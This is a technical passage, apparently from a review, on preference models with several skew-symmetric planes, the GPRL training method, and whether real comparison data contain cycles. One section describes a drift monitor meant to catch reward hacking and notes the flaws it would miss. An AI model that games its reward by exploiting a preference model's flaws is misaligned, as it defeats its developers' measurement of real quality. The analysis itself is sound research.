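The gains are clearest with the 2B preference model, where HRC adds almost 3 points on AlpacaEval and the schedule adds another 1.75. With the 8B model, all four methods score within 1.4 points of each other on AlpacaEval. On MT-Bench, the schedule lowers the 8B result from 8.21 to 7.86, below the untrained model's 8.07. A win rate near 40% on 805 prompts has a standard error of up to 1.7 points, so the smaller differences could be noise.

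GPM does slightly better than Bradley-Terry here even after length control, unlike in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Answers from models trained on GPM were also only 2% to 6% longer, compared with 17% to 65% in the earlier paper, so this training does not inevitably produce long answers.

Huang and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4o-mini, against a human annotator, and the two agreed on 88% of 500 pairs. They also used two other OpenAI models to judge the 8B policies. Both ranked Bradley-Terry, GPM and HRC with DSPPO in the same order, although with one of them the scores spanned only 0.9 points.

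### Does the order of the schedule matter?

Huang and colleagues also varied λ, using the 8B preference model. Negative values start with the planes and bring in the reward later.

| λ | −2 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled win rate | 37.27 | 38.66 | 40.21 | 40.62 | 41.09 | 40.85 | 41.54 | 41.90 | 40.15 |

They conclude that starting with the reward and adding the planes gradually helps. But a positive λ also gives the reward more weight in every round. With λ = 1, the average weights over the three rounds are 1.76 for the reward and 0.24 for the planes. Keeping these weights constant might work just as well, but the paper doesn't report testing this.

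At one extreme, λ = 2, the planes have a negative weight in all three rounds, so training pushes the policy against them, but the result is only half a point worse than with equal weights. At the other, λ = −2, the reward has a negative weight in all three rounds, yet the policy still improves on the untrained model's 33.13% by 4 points. A purely cyclic component would mostly average out and could hardly produce this improvement, so the planes probably contain a good deal of the ranking, as the off-center embeddings in the previous section also suggested.

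### An advantage for each plane

In May 2026, Umer and colleagues presented General Preference Reinforcement Learning (GPRL), which keeps the planes separate for longer before combining them. It builds on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement-learning method. GRPO samples a group of responses to a prompt and computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative one less probable. The policy generates new responses throughout training, rather than once per round.

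GPRL replaces the reward with the output of a GPM, whose parameters stay fixed:

1. The policy generates eight responses to a prompt, and GPM computes their embeddings, which have three planes.
2. In each plane, GPRL averages each response's scores against the other seven.
3. It divides each plane's averages by their own standard deviation. (It also subtracts their mean, but that is already zero.)
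4. It multiplies the results by the planes' weights and adds them up to get one advantage per response.
5. GRPO's usual update follows, with a limit on the size of each step and a penalty for moving far from the original policy.

The formula takes the weights from GPM's scale gate, but the experiments turned the gate off and set every weight to 1.

An example with two planes and three responses shows the effect of the separate normalization in step 3:

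| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score in plane 1 | 0.30 | 0 | −0.30 |
| Average score in plane 2 | −0.06 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Sum without normalization | 0.24 | 0.03 | −0.27 |
| Plane 1, normalized | 1.22 | 0 | −1.22 |
| Plane 2, normalized | −1.41 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Advantage | −0.19 | 0.71 | −0.52 |

Normalization changes the best response from A to B, because plane 1 no longer dominates and both planes count equally. Normalization prevents a plane with large scores, which might mostly reflect length, from outweighing the others. But it also gives more weight to planes in which the responses hardly differ, where the small differences may be noise.

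Cycles produce such noise. Suppose the policy has reached the equal mix of rock, paper and scissors, and a group of eight happens to contain three rocks, three scissors and two papers. The average scores are only 0.12 for rock, −0.12 for scissors and 0 for paper, but normalization turns them into advantages of 1.15, −1.15 and 0. The errors cancel over many groups, but each update depends on which responses happened to be sampled.

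The advantages also depend on how GPM divides the scores among its planes. When all planes have the same weight, some ways of mixing their coordinates change the scores within each plane but leave every total score unchanged. Two GPMs that give every comparison the same score can therefore train a policy differently.

### The drift monitor and its controller

Umer and colleagues want to detect reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score by exploiting a flaw in the preference model. They expect such a policy to produce responses that differ mainly in one plane. The drift monitor therefore measures each plane's share of the total variance in the average scores, before normalization. Drift is the KL divergence between the current shares and those at the start of training.

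If the drift exceeds 0.2, a controller lowers the weights of planes whose share has grown and raises the other weights. It also increases the penalty for moving away from the original policy. Suppose three planes start with equal shares and later have 70%, 15% and 15%. The drift is then 0.28, so the controller multiplies the planes' weights by 0.56, 1.22 and 1.22, and the penalty by 1.5. Once the drift falls below the threshold, the weights and the penalty gradually return to their starting values.

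The monitor cannot separate exploitation from real progress, since a policy may have good reasons to vary more in one respect than in another. It would also miss a flaw that affects all the planes equally. Umer and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.05 gave a length-controlled win rate of 52.44%, slightly worse than using no controller. They attribute this to the loss of useful signal.

### Results on AlpacaEval

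Umer and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three passes through the prompts. The table compares GPRL with GRPO on a Bradley-Terry reward. Both methods used 8B preference models trained on the same data. GPT-4-turbo was the judge, and win rates are in percent.

| Method | Length-controlled | Raw | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, Bradley-Terry reward | 41.92 | 40.51 | 1,893 |
| GPRL | 56.51 | 48.33 | 1,600 |
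| GPRL, one normalization for all planes | 52.34 | 47.86 | 2,104 |
| GPRL, no controller | 52.84 | not reported | 1,742 |

The lead of 14.6 points is large. With the same judge, GPM and Bradley-Terry differed by at most 4.5 points after length control in the third round of Zhang and colleagues' experiments. GPRL also avoids the long answers that GPM produced with GPO. Its raw win rate is almost the same as the 48.25% that Zhang and colleagues got from GPO with the 2B GPM, so its advantage over that policy is its much shorter answers.

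Separate normalization similarly raises the length-controlled rate by 4.2 points but the raw rate by only 0.5, while answers become about a quarter shorter. This supports the claim that it limits the influence of length. Neither normalization nor the controller explains most of the lead over GRPO, since GPRL stays more than 10 points ahead when either one is removed. With a single plane, GPRL reaches only 44.21%.

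The comparison somewhat overstates the lead. GRPO's result had peaked before the third epoch and was already falling, and the baseline has nothing like the controller, which can also tighten the penalty. The paper gives 43.18% elsewhere for what appears to be the same baseline.

The controller's benefit depends on how long training lasts. These are the length-controlled rates with the 8B GPM:

| Controller | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 |
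|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 49.74 | 55.92 | 52.84 | 51.46 | 47.82 |
| On | 49.83 | 53.96 | 56.51 | 56.84 | 56.47 |

Without the controller, the policy peaks at 55.92% after two epochs and then declines. That peak is less than one percentage point below the best result with the controller, so for this model the controller mainly removes the need to know when to stop training. With the 2B GPM, it also raises the peak from 48.62% to 51.08%.

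It is unclear how the controller achieves this. Without it, the drift at the end of the third epoch was 0.11 with the 8B GPM and 0.18 with the 2B one, both below the threshold of 0.2. Raising the threshold to 0.4 still gave 55.62%, nearly 3 points better than no controller. The drift may have been higher earlier in training, but the paper reports only the final values. Differences between training runs could also explain the gain, and the paper reports no repeated runs.

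### A proposition that assumes its conclusion

Umer and colleagues also offer a proof that GPRL resists reward hacking. They compare a balanced policy with one that exploits a single plane, doing better there and worse in all the others. They show that the exploiting policy gets the lower advantage if its total weighted losses exceed its weighted gain. But the advantage is the weighted sum over the planes, so this condition only restates the conclusion. They argue that normalization makes the condition likely to hold in training, but they don't prove it.

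Their comparison with ordinary rewards has the same weakness. They assume a reward that ranks the exploiting policy higher and conclude that GRPO would favor it. But a reward equal to the weighted sum of the planes' advantages would favor the balanced policy under exactly the same condition.

Like GRPO, GPRL ends with one number per response. A good enough result in one plane can still make up for poor results in the other two. Unlike an ordinary reward, the number depends on the other responses in the group, and cycles can influence training only through this dependence.

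The main comparisons with other methods all start from one base policy, and an automated judge decides the win rates. Umer and colleagues also report preliminary runs on three other base policies, where GPRL raised the length-controlled win rate by 11 to 34 points over the same models before GPRL training. With Gemma-2-9B-it, the rate reached 74.3%, compared with a published 72.4% for Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO), which trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. But the SimPO policy was trained on different preference labels, and Umer and colleagues did not train matching GRPO baselines on the three policies, so the runs don't show how much of the improvement comes from the planes.

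## How many dimensions real comparison data needs

Umer and colleagues trained with three planes, Zhang and colleagues tried one to four, and the lookup-table construction uses one plane per item. Even on the same data, the number of planes a model needs can vary greatly depending on whether it must reproduce every score exactly, get only the winner of each pair right, or predict comparisons that nobody has made yet.

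Reproducing the pairwise scores of n items exactly never takes more than n/2 planes, rounded down, but noisy scores nearly always take that many. For 100 items that means 50 planes, even if the items follow a perfect ranking and every deviation from additive scores is measurement error. We therefore learn little about the items from the number of planes an exact fit needs.

### Who beats whom

If only the winners matter, a perfect ranking fits in one plane, however irregular its scores are. Most other patterns need far more.

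A counting argument shows this. Among n items there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Without ties, each pair has two possible outcomes, so there are 2^(n(n−1)/2) possible win-loss tables, or 2^4950 for 100 items. A model with k planes has 2kn coordinates, and each score is a polynomial of degree 2 in them. A theorem that Hugh Warren published in 1968 limits how many combinations of signs a set of polynomials can take. For k planes, with no more coordinates than pairs, the limit is

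(2e(n − 1)/k)^(2kn)

where e is about 2.718. With 100 items and three planes, this comes to about 2^4492. Three planes can therefore represent fewer than one in 2^450 of the possible tables, and nearly every table needs at least four. For large n, the limit falls short of the number of tables whenever k is below about n/30. Most tables thus need a number of planes proportional to n, somewhere between n/30 and n/2.

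Rajkumar and colleagues prove that the worst tables, though not necessarily typical ones, need at least √n coordinates, or √n/2 planes. This bound is stricter than n/30 up to about 225 items and weaker beyond that. They note that their conjecture about very regular tables would imply growth in proportion to n. It would also imply the Hadamard conjecture, which concerns square grids of +1 and −1. The counting argument gives proportional growth without their conjecture, but it doesn't identify a particular table that needs that many planes.

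### Tables that fit in one plane

Rajkumar and colleagues show that a table without ties fits in one plane if and only if it is locally transitive, meaning that for every item, the items it beats form a ranking among themselves, and so do the items that beat it.

One direction of the equivalence follows from the half-turn criterion, because the items that i beats lie within the half turn counterclockwise from i, and the items that beat i lie within the other half turn.

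The other direction uses the fact that reversing an item's vector reverses all its results. In rock-paper-scissors, reversing paper's results gives the ranking rock, paper, scissors. Any locally transitive table becomes a ranking once the right items are reversed. A ranking fits in one plane, and reversing the same vectors again restores the original table in that plane.

This also makes it possible to count the tables exactly. There are 2^(n−1) ways to choose which of the other items the first item beats. Reverse the items that beat it, so that it now beats everyone. The remaining items must then form a ranking, which leaves (n − 1)! possibilities. The product of the two numbers, as a share of all tables, shrinks quickly:

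| Items | Tables that fit in one plane | Share of all tables |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 100% |
| 4 | 48 | 75% |
| 5 | 384 | 37.5% |
| 6 | 3,840 | 11.7% |
| 8 | 645,120 | 0.24% |
| 10 | 185,794,560 | 0.0005% |

The ranking that contradicts the fewest comparisons is also easy to find for a one-plane table. Finding it is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known for all tables. For a locally transitive table, Rajkumar and colleagues show that ordinary quicksort, starting from any item, finds the order of the items around the circle. Cutting the circle at each of its n gaps gives n rankings, and the best of these contradicts the fewest comparisons of any ranking.

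For other tables, they prove an upper bound that depends on the upsets. For any ranking of the items, if m items beat at least one item ranked above them, then m + 1 planes are enough, one for the ranking and one for each of the m items to correct its results. For example, if the only upsets among 100 players are the last player's wins over 40 others scattered through the ranking, two planes are enough. Reversing vectors doesn't require more planes, so the bound also holds if m is counted after reversing any chosen set of items.

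Rajkumar and colleagues applied this theory to 114 tables from elections, surveys about sushi and cars, and similar sources, with 5 to 23 items each. Of these, 76 were locally transitive, so one plane can represent the winner of every pair. The other 38 need at least two planes, and for those with at most nine items, the upper bound was two or three planes. These tables are thus much simpler than random ones. But the 76 include any plain rankings, and the paper doesn't report how many of them contain a cycle.

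### Unseen comparisons

Adding a plane improves predictions only if the data are good enough to estimate it. The scores of n items in k planes have 2kn − k(2k + 1) free parameters. For 100 items, that is 197 with one plane, 579 with three, 1,790 with ten and 4,950 with fifty. If a plane is real but weak, leaving it out can give better predictions than estimating it badly. The best number of planes for a given set of items therefore tends to grow with the amount of data.

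Noise can also produce an apparent plane. If 100 items are equally good and each pair is compared 25 times, the observed log-odds have a standard error of about 0.4. By a standard result on random matrices, the largest plane in a table of such noise has a weight of about 8, enough to shift a typical win probability by about 3 percentage points. Each added plane would improve the fit to these results, so only results left out of the fit can show how many planes are useful.

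### Cycles in recorded comparisons

Duan and colleagues counted three-item cycles in their seven data sets, and describe this as the first such survey in data mining. In five of the sets, more than half of the items belonged to at least one cycle. The table also gives the average number of records per possible pair, calculated from their totals.

| Data set | Items | Records per pair | Reported cycle rate | Items in a cycle |
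|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi A | 10 | 2,222 | 0% | 0 |
| Sushi B | 100 | 5 | 26.87% | 92 |
| Jester jokes | 100 | 180 | 1.77% | 97 |
| MovieLens films | 1,682 | 0.1 | 0.19% | 1,130 |
| Election A5 | 16 | 369 | 0.44% | 6 |
| Street Fighter | 35 | 8 | 23.86% | 34 |
| Dota | 757 | 0.04 | 97.58% | 550 |

The three highest rates must include ties or use a different denominator from the one Duan and colleagues describe. They say they divide by the number of possible directed loops, which is two per triple because A, B and C can form a cycle in either direction. Without ties, only one of the two can occur, and at most about a quarter of all triples can be cyclic, so the rate cannot exceed 14% with 35 or more items. Ties and a different denominator are both plausible explanations where most pairs have few or no records.

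The sushi dataset with thousands of records per pair has no cycles, while in the one with five per pair, 92 of the 100 items appear in at least one cycle. The two sets contain different items, but chance alone would produce many cycles in the second because it has so few records per pair. If 60% of people prefer one kind of sushi to another, most people in a random sample of five will prefer the less popular kind 32% of the time.

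Makhijani and Ugander counted cyclic triples in some of the same data and found far fewer. If every result were a coin toss, 25% of triples would be cyclic.

| Data set | Cyclic triples | All triples | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven elections | 29 | 1,757 | 1.7% |
| Jester jokes | 90 | 161,700 | 0.06% |
| Street Fighter | 476 | 6,545 | 7.3% |

Three of the elections have no cycles, and the highest count is 18, in an election with 13 candidates. The two papers agree on Election A5. Duan and colleagues' rate of 0.44% is five of its 1,120 directed loops, and Makhijani and Ugander also report five cycles. On the jokes, Duan and colleagues' rate implies about 5,700 cycles, while Makhijani and Ugander report 90. The papers list very different numbers of records for the jokes, so the two teams probably converted the ratings into comparisons differently.

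Even the Street Fighter figure probably overstates the real cycles. Its 25,000 games amount to 42 per pair, so an observed win rate has a standard error of almost 8 percentage points, and most matchups are close. Makhijani and Ugander's fitted models contain fewer cycles than the data, with 187 in the blade-chest model and 167 in their majority model. In the majority model's most strongly cyclic triple, the weakest of the three favorites has only a 59% chance of winning. That model gives each item three numbers, but in every data set most of the variation among items lay along a single direction. The variation was least concentrated in Street Fighter.

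The number of items that belong to a cycle is an even poorer measure than the number of cycles. In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober give an example with 102 items in a perfect ranking except for one reversed pair. If the reversed items are two places apart in the ranking, there is one cyclic triple. If they are the first and the last, there are 100, and every item belongs to at least one.

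### Do individual people have cyclic preferences?

Psychologists have long reported cycles in individuals' choices. The best-known study is Amos Tversky's from 1969. Participants saw five gambles in pairs, with each of the ten pairs appearing 20 times among other questions. Tversky counted one gamble as preferred to another if the participant chose it more than half the time, and looked for cycles in these majorities.

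Regenwetter and colleagues argue that such a cycle does not show that anyone ever had cyclic preferences. In their example, a dissertation adviser can meet at the alumni center (A), the business library (B) or the coffee shop (C). She chooses between two of these places at a time and always picks the one closer to where she is teaching. Her ranking is ABC on Mondays, BCA on Wednesdays and CAB on Fridays. Over many meetings, she chooses A over B two thirds of the time, and does the same for B over C and C over A, although her choices on any one day follow a single ranking.

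They therefore test whether a person's choices could come from a mixture of rankings, with the person following one ranking at one time and another at another. Any ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle. In a mixture, the three probabilities around a cycle can therefore add up to at most 2:

P(A, B) + P(B, C) + P(C, A) ≤ 2

The adviser's choices reach this limit exactly. Suppose a second adviser chooses A over B and B over C 90% of the time, but A over C only 70% of the time. The majorities agree with the ranking ABC. But the probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, which add up to 2.1. This is above the limit, so no mixture of rankings can produce these choices. The test therefore rules out some choices that have no cyclic majorities, and allows some that do.

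Regenwetter and colleagues reexamined Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, some of them designed to provoke cycles. They found about as many violations of the limit as chance alone would produce at a 5% error rate. This is a strong argument against the view that people often have stable, pronounced cycles, but a weaker one against mild cycles. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but chooses accordingly only 60% of the time, passes the test because the three probabilities add up to 1.8, which is within the limit.

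The result matters here because both Zhang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues cite Tversky's paper as evidence of cyclic human preferences. But an embedding model can be useful even if Regenwetter and colleagues are right. When the day is unknown, the probabilities of the adviser's choices form a cycle. Bradley-Terry would predict 50% for each pair, while a model with one plane can predict the correct two thirds. If the model is also given the day, the cycle disappears and three separate rankings are enough. The number of planes a model needs therefore depends on its inputs as well as on who is choosing.

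### Pooling people

The same arithmetic applies when each member of a crowd has a ranking. The 100 delegates' cycle over budget proposals has probabilities of 0.70, 0.55 and 0.55, which add up to 1.80. Pooled rankings can produce a three-item cycle in which every preference holds two thirds of the time, but not one in which every preference holds more often than that. For a cycle of m items, the limit is (m − 1)/m.

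The strength of a cycle therefore helps identify its source. When people disagree but each have a ranking, pooling their votes can produce only mild three-item cycles. If the three win probabilities are equal, they can be at most two thirds, or log-odds of 0.69. A three-item cycle with win probabilities of 0.9, like those in games, cannot arise this way. Detecting even the strongest pooled cycle takes about 40 votes on each pair, since with fewer votes a two-thirds result is within two standard errors of an even split.

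Large crowds don't always produce useful cycles, either. Extra coordinates did not improve predictions of the votes on Chatbot Arena.

### Language-model judges

Developers often use language models instead of people to compare responses, but it is hard to tell from a model's verdicts how often its preferences form cycles.

Some data sets exclude cycles by construction. If a judge rates each response overall and the developer labels the higher-rated response in each pair as preferred, the pairs always agree with a ranking. Zhang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues built cycles from UltraFeedback's ratings by switching the criterion between pairs, so their data doesn't show how common cycles are either.

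Judges that compare two responses directly can produce cycles, but random variation in their choices can too. Suppose a judge follows the Bradley-Terry model and prefers A to B and B to C with probability 0.7 each, and therefore A to C with probability about 0.84. If it compares each pair once, it produces a cycle about 15% of the time, although its underlying preferences are additive.

The order in which a judge sees the responses can also create cycles. A judge that always chooses the first response has no preferences about content, but if the order is random for each pair, 25% of its triples will be cyclic, the same as with coin tosses. A meaningful count of cycles would require showing the judge each pair in both orders, repeating the comparisons if the verdicts vary, and comparing the number of cycles with what an additive judge would produce.

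### GPM from one to four planes

Another approach is to train the same model with different numbers of planes and compare the results. Zhang and colleagues did this for GPM with one to four planes, with and without the scale gate and fixed-length embeddings. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench, in percent.

| Base model and set-up | 1 plane | 2 planes | 3 planes | 4 planes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
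| Gemma-2B, gate and fixed length | 80.33 | 80.43 | 82.29 | 81.00 |
| Gemma-2B, gate only | 81.80 | 81.33 | 81.33 | 82.05 |
| Gemma-2B, fixed length only | 80.39 | 80.46 | 81.05 | 80.18 |
| Gemma-2B, neither | 80.98 | 81.06 | 80.81 | 81.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, gate and fixed length | 91.37 | 91.60 | 91.86 | 91.90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, gate only | 90.74 | 90.18 | 90.29 | 90.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fixed length only | 91.08 | 91.17 | 90.68 | 90.59 |
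| Llama-3.1-8B, neither | 91.50 | 91.56 | 90.77 | 90.39 |

With the full design on Llama, accuracy rises steadily as planes are added, but only from 91.37% to 91.90%. At four planes, changing the gate and the fixed length changes accuracy by 1.5 points, almost three times as much. Most of that difference comes from the reasoning category, where accuracy ranges from 90.2% to 95.4%. In the other three set-ups on Llama, extra planes either barely help or reduce accuracy. Averaged over all four set-ups, accuracy with four planes is 0.2 points higher than with one on Gemma and 0.3 points lower on Llama.

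The one-plane column also gives an estimate of the noise between training runs, if the experiments used the released code. In that code the gate has no effect on a single plane, so the one-plane models with and without the gate would be the same model trained twice. Their results differ by 0.06 and 0.82 points on Gemma and by 0.29 and 0.76 on Llama. The gain of 0.53 points from three extra planes on Llama is within this range.

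Zhang and colleagues conclude that the best dimension depends on the base model and the task. The results are equally consistent with dimension making little difference on this benchmark and chance determining which one scores best.

### A second plane on RewardBench 2

Huang and colleagues also tested both GPM and HRC with one and two planes, on a different benchmark. The table includes the versions of HRC with one part removed.

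| Model | Gemma-2B, 1 plane | Gemma-2B, 2 planes | Llama-3.1-8B, 1 plane | Llama-3.1-8B, 2 planes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPM | 55.32 | 56.40 | 70.08 | 69.69 |
| HRC | 57.63 | 57.12 | 70.95 | 70.67 |
| HRC, no gate | 56.49 | 56.76 | 70.55 | 71.04 |
| HRC, no clipping | 57.11 | 57.24 | 70.61 | 70.48 |
| HRC, no fixed length | 56.84 | 56.78 | 69.98 | 71.25 |

The second plane raises the score in five of the ten comparisons and lowers it in the other five. For GPM, it raises the score on Gemma and lowers it on Llama, but the effect varies by domain. On Gemma, GPM with two planes gets 21 more prompts right on staying on topic and 19 fewer on factuality. On Llama, the whole decline comes from eight math problems, and the average over the other domains rises slightly.

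### More planes in reinforcement learning

The number of planes has its clearest effect in GPRL, where Umer and colleagues trained policies with GPMs of one to six planes. The table gives win rates in percent on AlpacaEval 2.0, and the average answer length for the 8B GPM.

| Planes | Length-controlled, 2B GPM | Length-controlled, 8B GPM | Raw, 8B GPM | Average length, 8B GPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
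| 1 | 39.92 | 44.21 | 41.07 | 1,738 |
| 2 | 47.30 | 51.86 | 45.92 | 1,671 |
| 3 | 51.08 | 56.51 | 48.33 | 1,600 |
| 4 | 50.62 | 56.18 | 47.94 | 1,612 |
| 6 | 49.81 | 55.74 | 47.41 | 1,648 |

The rise of 12.3 points from one plane to three is far larger than any change on the RewardBench tests, and it is almost as large with the 2B model. The decline after three planes is at most 1.3 points, which is less than the standard error of a win rate on 805 prompts.

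But changing the number of planes also changes the training algorithm. A single plane always holds 100% of the variance, so the drift is zero and the controller never acts. Without the controller, three planes reach 52.84% with the 8B GPM, which reduces the gain over one plane to 8.6 points.

Using more planes can also make the training signal larger. GPRL scales the scores in each plane to the same spread, multiplies them by the planes' weights and adds them up. If every weight is 1 and the scores in three planes are uncorrelated, the advantages are about 1.7 times as large as with one plane, and larger still if the scores are positively correlated. The formula does not rescale this sum, and the penalty for moving away from the original policy starts at the same value, so more planes can let the policy move further. A one-plane run with larger advantages or a smaller penalty would show how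 much of the gain this explains.

Umer and colleagues attribute the plateau at three planes to the Skywork training data, which they think reward only a few distinct qualities. GPM's results on RewardBench do little to support this, since Zhang and colleagues also trained on Skywork data and found no number of planes that was consistently best. Another possible explanation, which Umer and colleagues also mention, is that planes beyond the useful ones contain mostly noise, and the algorithm normalizes each plane separately, which gives that noise as much influence as the useful planes. In that case, the plateau shows how many planes GPRL can use, which may differ from how many the preferences need.

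### Why one pair per prompt is not enough

A dataset with only one pair of responses per prompt can't be used to determine the dimension of the preferences, however many prompts it has. A Bradley-Terry model that gives each response its own reward can match the single score for each prompt as well as a model with 100 planes.

Each prompt needs several responses before the data can rule anything out:

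| Responses per prompt | Pairs | What the scores can show |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Nothing about the dimension |
| 3 | 3 | Whether the scores are additive, and whether there is a cycle |
| 4 | 6 | Whether one plane is enough |
| 6 | 15 | Whether two planes are enough |
| 8 | 28 | Whether three planes are enough |

The reason is that n responses always fit in n/2 planes, rounded down. Showing that k planes are too few thus takes at least 2k + 2 responses to the same prompt. With four responses, one plane can reproduce the scores exactly if and only if

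s(A, B) s(C, D) − s(A, C) s(B, D) + s(A, D) s(B, C) = 0

For example, suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and all three beat D, each with a score of 1. The expression is then 1 × 1 − (−1) × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3, so these preferences need a second plane.

The compared pairs also have to form closed loops. If a judge compares one of eight responses with each of the other seven and makes no other comparisons, ratings can match all seven scores.

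A language model shares its parameters across prompts, so training on one pair affects its predictions for others. A model with more planes may then predict new pairs better because its form is easier to learn, even if every preference follows a ranking. Higher scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 are therefore weak evidence of how many planes the preferences need, since a single reward could also achieve them.

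A direct test would involve collecting several responses to each prompt, having judges compare every pair repeatedly and in both orders, and predicting the results for some pairs from the results for the others. Telling a 60% preference from an even split takes about a hundred verdicts per pair, or 2,800 for a single prompt with eight responses.

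## Whether the dimensions can be interpreted

Papers on skew-symmetric models often interpret a plane in the embedding space, for example as a trade-off between two skills or two qualities of a response. Whether such an interpretation makes sense depends first on how much of the embedding the scores determine.

In one plane, any linear map that preserves signed area leaves every score unchanged. The table shows the three-item example from the first section after a stretch and after a rotation, the two kinds of such map mentioned there.

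| | Original | Stretched | Rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 1) |
| B | (2, 2) | (4, 1) | (−2, 2) |
| C | (0, 1) | (0, 0.5) | (−1, 0) |
| Score of A against B | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Score of B against C | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Score of A against C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Distance from A to B | 2.24 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| Distance from C to B | 2.24 | 4.03 | 2.24 |

If we called the first coordinate "helpfulness", B would be the most helpful item in the first two embeddings and the least helpful in the third. Distances are no more reliable, since A and C are equally far from B in the original, but C is almost twice as far away in the stretched version. The freedom to choose among these embeddings is also why a fitted blade does not measure attacking skill.

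With several planes, the score is v_iᵀ J v_j, where v_i is the whole vector of item i and J is the fixed matrix that pairs up the coordinates. A linear map M is called symplectic if MᵀJM = J, and applying such a map to every vector leaves all the scores the same. If an embedding has as few planes as its scores allow, every other embedding of that size with the same scores can be obtained from it by applying a symplectic map.

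Some of these maps move a contribution from one plane to another. In the next example, the map rotates the first coordinates of the two planes, as a pair, by 45 degrees, and does the same to the second coordinates.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A, planes 1 and 2 | (1, 0) and (0, 0) | (0.71, 0) and (0.71, 0) |
| B, planes 1 and 2 | (0, 0.71) and (0, 0.71) | (0, 0) and (0, 1) |
| Contribution of plane 1 | 0.71 | 0 |
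| Contribution of plane 2 | 0 | 0.71 |

A beats B by the same score in both embeddings, but the advantage comes entirely from plane 1 in the first and entirely from plane 2 in the second.

### What narrows the freedom

GPM gives every embedding a length of 1. This rules out stretches if there are enough responses, but it doesn't rule out the last example, where all the vectors have length 1 before and after the change.

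Distinct plane weights rule out mixing between planes. If plane 1 had a weight of 0.6 and plane 2 a weight of 0.4, moving the contribution from one to the other would change the total score. If the weights are nearly equal, however, small errors in the data are enough to mix the planes.

The table counts the continuous parameters of the maps that remain.

| Restrictions | One plane | Three planes |
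|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 21 |
| Fixed length, equal weights | 1 | 9 |
| Fixed length, distinct weights | 1 | 3 |

In the last row, the only freedom left is to rotate each plane by its own angle. The normal form of a score matrix leaves the same freedom, though it requires perpendicular columns instead of vectors of equal length. So even in the best case, the two axes within a plane are arbitrary, and only the plane as a whole could have a meaning. For example, we can learn something about the model from the length of the average embedding that Huang and colleagues measured, but not from its direction.

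The last two rows also assume many responses to the same prompt. With one plane and two responses, turns of 30 and 150 degrees give the same score, and telling them apart requires a third response. With three planes, the fixed length can rule out every stretch only if the prompt has at least 12 responses when the weights are equal, or 18 when they are distinct, but training data with one pair per prompt have only two.

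### From prompt to prompt

GPM compares only responses to the same prompt. We could therefore apply a different map to the embeddings for each prompt without changing any prediction. A response at 30 degrees might be concise if the prompt is about code and polite if the prompt is a complaint, and no comparison in the training data would contradict this.

The meaning of each dimension could plausibly be somewhat consistent across prompts, because GPM uses the same output matrix for every prompt, and reusing a direction lets the model apply what it learned from one prompt to another. But the language model beneath that matrix can compute different features for different prompts, and the loss doesn't penalize this, so consistency needs to be measured.

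### Reading areas instead of axes

Statisticians met this problem decades before language models. John Gower proposed in 1977 to plot the asymmetries in a table with one plane at a time, using the normal form. Constantine and Gower (1978), in *Graphical Representation of Asymmetric Matrices*, explain how to read such a plot:

- The score between two items is twice the area of the triangle they form with the origin, with a sign that depends on their order.
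- Two items on the same line through the origin have a score of zero, however far apart they are.
- All items on a line parallel to the one from the origin to item A have the same score against A.
- If all the items lie on a straight line that misses the origin, the scores are differences of ratings.

All of these readings remain correct under any map that preserves signed area. Most also remain correct if plotting software stretches one axis, because every area changes by the same factor and comparisons between areas still hold.

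Their example with real data uses an experiment by Köster, which measured how much exposure to one odor reduces the share of people who can detect another. Exposure to dioxan lowered the detection of cyclopentanol by 28.6 percentage points, while the reverse effect was 8.5 points. The skew-symmetric part is half the difference, about 10 points.

For the seven odors in this set, one plane accounts for 87% of the squared asymmetry, and the points lie close to a straight line, so a single number per odor describes most of the asymmetry. Dioxan has the highest value, 4.2, and cyclopentanol the lowest, −4.7. These values give a difference of 8.9, while the observed difference is 10.

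In a second set of seven odors, one plane accounts for 77% of the asymmetry. Most of it comes from two odors, m-xylene and methyl salicylate. The other five lie nearly on a line through the origin, so they affect one another about equally in both directions, while m-xylene and methyl salicylate lie off that line. Constantine and Gower draw these conclusions without naming either axis.

Areas can also measure cycles. In a single plane, the scores around three items sum to twice the signed area of the triangle the items form. For A, B and C in the first table, the sum is 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. Strang and colleagues point out that the area stays the same if we add a constant vector to every item. Doing so changes only the part of the scores that a rating can represent.

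### Trade-offs in Pokémon

In Principal Trade-off Analysis, Strang and colleagues decompose a score table into planes and study the largest ones. To interpret a plane, they color its points by attributes not used in the decomposition and look for a pattern.

Their Pokémon example starts from records of fights between 800 creatures. They removed 65 "legendary" ones and used logistic regression to turn the results into a table of scores. Three of the first four planes have a fairly clear interpretation:

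- In the first plane, the points lie on a curve that does not go round the origin, so the plane gives a ranking. A creature's position on the curve closely follows its speed.
- In the second, creatures of the same elemental type form clusters. The triangle of water, fire and grass contains the origin, and the direction of the cycle is the one in the game's rules.
- In the fourth, the angle follows the date of release. Newer creatures have an advantage over those released just before them, and this advantage wraps round the circle.

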